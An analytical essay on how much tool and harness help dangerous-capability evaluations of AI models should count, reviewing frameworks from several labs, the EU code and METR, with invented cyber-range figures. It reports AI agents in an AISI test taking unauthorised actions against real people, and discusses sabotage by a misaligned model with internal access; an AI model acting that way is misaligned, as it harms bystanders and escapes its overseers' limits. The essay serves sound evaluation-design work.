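A dangerous-capability evaluation usually leads to a decision, such as whether a developer should add safeguards before releasing a model. If the model can carry out an attack through one interface but not through another, someone has to decide which result counts. Evaluators generally prefer the result from the interface that gives the model more help. Their reasons are good, but they justify some kinds of help much better than others.

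### Why evaluators add help on purpose

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance in a test, through better prompts, extra training or more helpful tools. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often do as much of it as they can, mainly because missing a real danger can do far more harm than a false alarm.

Suppose safeguards waste C if the model turns out to be harmless, and save L, after subtracting their cost, if it is dangerous. If p is the probability that it is dangerous, adding them is worthwhile when

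p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (C + L). If L is 99 times C, a developer should add the safeguards whenever the probability is above 1%. The stakes may well be that lopsided. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on catastrophic risks, the company counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI took a similarly cautious approach in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. At that point it had experts' assessments and only a few days of new test results. Less than four weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

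Another reason to give models help in these evaluations is that attackers can build tools. Booz Allen cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which AI did almost all of the work. People who can organize such a campaign can also install security software or write their own, so a test that forbids both is realistic only for attackers who make unusually little effort.

People also keep finding better prompts and writing better harnesses for a model after its release, even if the model stays the same. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't withdraw them if a new harness makes them dangerous.

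### What overestimation costs

The inequality above shows how small a probability of danger should be enough to justify safeguards, but it doesn't justify reporting a higher probability than the evidence supports. If evaluators exaggerate the danger to be safe, and the developer then applies a cautious threshold, they count the same caution twice. It is better to report the most accurate estimate and put the caution in the threshold.

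False alarms can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That overhead may be reasonable for a model that can break into well-protected systems, but a developer that monitors every model this way will have less to spend on other safeguards.

An inflated score can also lead people to misdirect safeguards. With the Incalmo layer, even small models attacked most of the test networks successfully. If a tool makes nearly any model dangerous, restricting only the most capable model won't help much, and fixing the weaknesses that the tool exploits might help more.

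Thresholds become less useful too. If nearly every model passes a test, developers can't use it to decide which models need stronger protection. And if people mistake an assisted score for a measure of what a model can do alone, they may expect autonomous attacks within months. When none happen, they may not take the next warning seriously, even if it is correct.

Realistic tools can cause harm during the test itself. AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation, "mirroring the tools an attacker would have" (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). In a small number of runs, the agents took actions against real people that their task did not allow. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. These changes seem right, but a test with restricted internet access may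 understate what an attacker with full access could do.

### What the frameworks require

Anthropic's rules on elicitation have become less specific with each major rewrite. The 2023 version of its policy set figures, such as using 1% of computing power for elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with a general requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries", explaining that specific methods can become outdated. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, contains neither rule and sets no requirements for tools or harnesses. Anthropic instead promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish its evidence and reasoning every three to six months.

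The policy's thresholds still provide some guidance, because they describe who would use the model or where it would work. The last column below is an inference from those descriptions, not part of the policy:

| Threshold | Situation it describes | Help that a realistic test might include |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Public tools and information |
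| New types of chemical or biological weapon | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Custom software and trained laboratory staff |
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | A model with extensive access to sensitive assets, for example inside an AI company | The company's own internal tools |
| Automated AI research | Models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at no more than five times the cost | Anything Anthropic could build within that cost |

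Anthropic has also admitted to the opposite error, testing with too little help. In a review of its first year under the policy, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason before answering, or keeping the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). It considered the risk of substantially underestimating the model's capabilities low. In another case, it finished a round of tests three days late and reported that the extra time had improved elicitation.

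OpenAI gives more explicit instructions. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it aims to use the best available scaffolds to approximate everything a relevant adversary could get out of a model. It also treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the AI Lab Watch blog. But the commentary says the framework "does not discuss details of the capability evals", so evaluators still have to decide which tools are realistic.

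OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra had become the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It says that "with the right tools and access", Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is a claim about a model with help, so how worrying it is depends partly on who can get those tools and that access.

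OpenAI's rules may soon change, as Constantin reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, addresses legal requirements and has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind takes a similar approach to OpenAI's. It aims to test models with suitable scaffolding so that the results also cover systems people are likely to build with them.

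Under the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers who sign the safety chapter agree to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. They also agree to match the model's expected use, including similar tools and scaffolding. These two requirements may call for separate tests, because a lone novice and a large company's software team could have very different interfaces.

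METR (2025) based a sample framework for developers mainly on this chapter, but doesn't consider the framework state of the art or sufficient to reduce risks to an acceptable level. METR's earlier guidelines on elicitation recommend reviewing failed runs to separate real limits of the model from failures that better prompts or tools could plausibly fix. This is a good way to check a low score, because a model that keeps failing when a parser rejects its commands may succeed after a single software update.

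### Which interface should count?

Booz Allen argues for testing whole systems because evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk". Berman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about robots. On this view, evaluators should test a model through the most helpful interface an attacker could obtain, since the harm to victims is the same whether the model or its software caused it.

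The difficulty is that "could obtain" has no clear limit. A wealthy attacker could hire a whole team of experts and hand them a language model that adds almost nothing. So evaluators also need to know how the same attacker would do with the same tools but without the model:

added danger = success with model and tools − success with tools alone

In the biology trial, the group with only internet access served as the baseline. Without a baseline, a high score could mean that the model is dangerous or that the tools were already dangerous without it.

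Others would test mainly on primitives, as Fu and colleagues recommend for robot programming. This makes models easier to compare, and nobody can mistake an engineer's work for the model's. It also seems suitable for assessing the risk that a model might escape human control, because nobody would be building tools for such a model.

But a model working against its developer would not necessarily start with primitives. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage describes systems with extensive access to sensitive assets, and such a system may already have excellent tools because employees want it to do useful work. The most realistic test of this threat would use the interface the company has given the model, and a test on primitives could badly understate the danger.

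Testing at several levels avoids having to choose one interface for every purpose. Anthropic's January 2026 report on network attacks did this and stated whether each result was with or without the custom toolkit. A benchmark unrelated to dangerous capabilities shows how much a reader's impression can depend on which result they see. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announced that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the test, measured 63% at first and 99% through a new harness.

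Several scores take more time and money to produce than one, and they let people quote whichever suits them. To prevent selective quoting, evaluators could decide before the test which score to use for each decision. For example, they could use the score with public tools to assess misuse by novices, and the score with the company's internal tools to assess sabotage. This is probably the best of the three approaches, if evaluators can explain why each interface is realistic. Four questions can help them explain this.

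### Does the interface exist outside the test?

Dangerous-capability evaluations should count assistance from the interface when an agent could get the same assistance outside the test. Free security software and walking controllers for robot dogs meet this condition. A simulator's exact list of object positions isn't available in the real world, so a score that depends on it shows little about what the agent could do with a real robot.

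Some help exists but is hard to get. For *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The results therefore apply to someone who has bypassed the safeguards, and AISI notes that they don't reflect what the models would do in public use with the safeguards on. Testing this way still makes sense, because a developer needs to know what the models can do without safeguards to judge how strong the safeguards must be.

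The answer can also change within months, as frameworks such as MHS make it easier to connect models to laboratory equipment. Evaluators should record the date of their answer and revisit it when new tools appear.

### Is it general, or built for these tasks?

Fitting an interface to a benchmark's tasks can raise an agent's success rate on those tasks. To estimate by how much, evaluators can freeze the interface and ask people who haven't seen it to write new tasks. If the success rate falls from 80% on the old tasks to 60% on the new ones, and the two sets are equally hard, about 20 points of the original score came from fitting the interface to the old tasks.

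A specialized interface can be realistic, since an attacker targeting one company will also build tools for that company. But the attacker has to discover the weaknesses first, while a benchmark's designers may already know them because they put them there. A fair test can include specialized tools as long as their builders have only the information a real attacker would have.

AISI avoided part of this problem in Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, by not planting a route for the attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra found a way in and solved it in every completed run. Their success is much better evidence that they can find weaknesses for themselves than success on a network with a known solution would be.

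### Could the model or a likely user build it, and at what cost?

If a model can build its own tools, evaluators don't have to supply them. They can give it primitives, time and computing power, and count whatever it builds as its own work. A short time limit would undermine this approach by ruling out tools that take a day to write.

For tools that a person would have to build, evaluators could recruit a few programmers with the skills of a likely attacker, give them a similar budget and access to the model, and see what they produce. The high-level score is already relevant if they finish in a week, but it is relevant to far fewer people if they need a year and a laboratory.

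Running a model is often cheap. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's estimates that one attempt at a cyber range, using 100 million tokens, costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At these prices, an attacker can afford many attempts, so an evaluation that allows only one may understate the danger.

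### Does it supply something that reality would not?

An interface can give away information, such as a map of the network or the location of a weakness. It can also include human labor that is easy to overlook, such as technicians' repairs to laboratory robots.

An evaluation's opponents may also be unrealistically passive, and taking away the model's tools won't correct for that. A model that scores 10% with primitives on a network without defenders might score 2% if defenders were present.

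One test can contain errors in both directions. The Decoder notes that AISI's results for open models may be slightly too low, because the institute did not tune those models for the tests, while the ranges lacked defenses that most real targets would have. The two errors may not cancel out, because they may differ greatly in size and tuning a model does not show how it would cope with a defender. Zero Energy's stronger security controls reduce this problem for newer results.

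### A worked example

Suppose evaluators test a model on 100 simulated company networks, through three interfaces. All the figures are invented:

| Interface | What it supplies | Networks compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Task-built | Commands written by people who knew the networks' weaknesses | 80% |
| Public tools | Free security software and an open-source harness | 45% |
| Primitives | A command line, with no security software and no internet access | 10% |

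The 10% score is the most direct evidence of what the model can do alone, but it may underestimate a model with internet access, which could download the public tools itself. The 45% score doesn't show whether the model could do this, because somebody else had installed the tools and set up the harness for that test. To find out, the evaluators would have to add a fourth test that gives the model primitives, a controlled copy of the internet and enough time. The 80% score shows that the model can usually handle whatever the task-built interface leaves to it, but not that it can manage without that interface.

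For a skilled attacker, 45% is a better starting point, since anyone with the right skills can get the public tools. Whether 80% is also realistic depends on whether the attacker could build something as good as the task-built interface without already knowing the weaknesses. Suppose this is possible and costs $50,000, and each attempt costs $85. If the attacker reuses the tools on n targets, then

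cost per success = (50,000 / n + 85) / 0.80

With public tools, the cost per success is 85 / 0.45, or about $189. With custom tools, it is about $731 for 100 targets and falls below $189 only at about 757 targets or more. A criminal who doesn't care who the victims are would therefore do better with public tools unless the custom ones work on that many targets. A government that wants to break into one particular company might pay $50,000 to raise its chances from 45% to 80%.

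If an attacker can try repeatedly, the risk implied by the 10% also depends on how much the chance of success varies between networks. If every network has a 10% chance of being compromised in each attempt, ten independent attempts on each would compromise about 65% of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If one network in ten is always compromised and the others never are, ten attempts on each still compromise only 10%. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by repeating the runs on each network.

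None of the three scores shows how much danger the model adds, because that depends on what the same attacker could do without it. If the attacker can compromise 45% of the networks using the model and the public tools, the model adds 5 percentage points if the attacker could compromise 40% with the tools alone, and 40 points if the attacker could compromise only 5%. All three scores are also probably too high for companies with active defenders.

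The large gap between 10% and 80% is a warning that next year's model may succeed on many more networks without the software, because the current model already does enough of the work to succeed on most networks when software does the rest. As with Incalmo, the 80% is a better forecast if the software supplies general skills than if it reveals where the weaknesses are. Anthropic describes the move from needing specialized tools to working without them as consistent with other trends in AI.

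To measure how fast the gap is closing, the evaluators should also run last year's model through the same three interfaces. Suppose it scored 78%, 15% and 0%. The task-built score would have risen by only 2 points while the score with public tools tripled, so someone who tracked only the task-built score would have missed nearly all of the progress.

Averaging the three results would be misleading because the average depends on which interfaces the evaluators include and hides the differences between scores. The average here is 45%, which happens to equal the score with public tools. If the evaluators added a second task-built interface with which the model also scored 80%, the average would rise to about 54% although the model hadn't changed. A different model that scored 45% through all three interfaces would have the same average as this one, but it would succeed more than four times as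 often with primitives.

A weighted average can make sense if the weights describe a real situation. If an attacker had custom tools for a fifth of its targets and public tools for the others, and the test networks resembled those targets, its expected success rate would be 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 45%, or 52%. The 10% success rate without tools would have no weight, because this attacker always gives the model tools.
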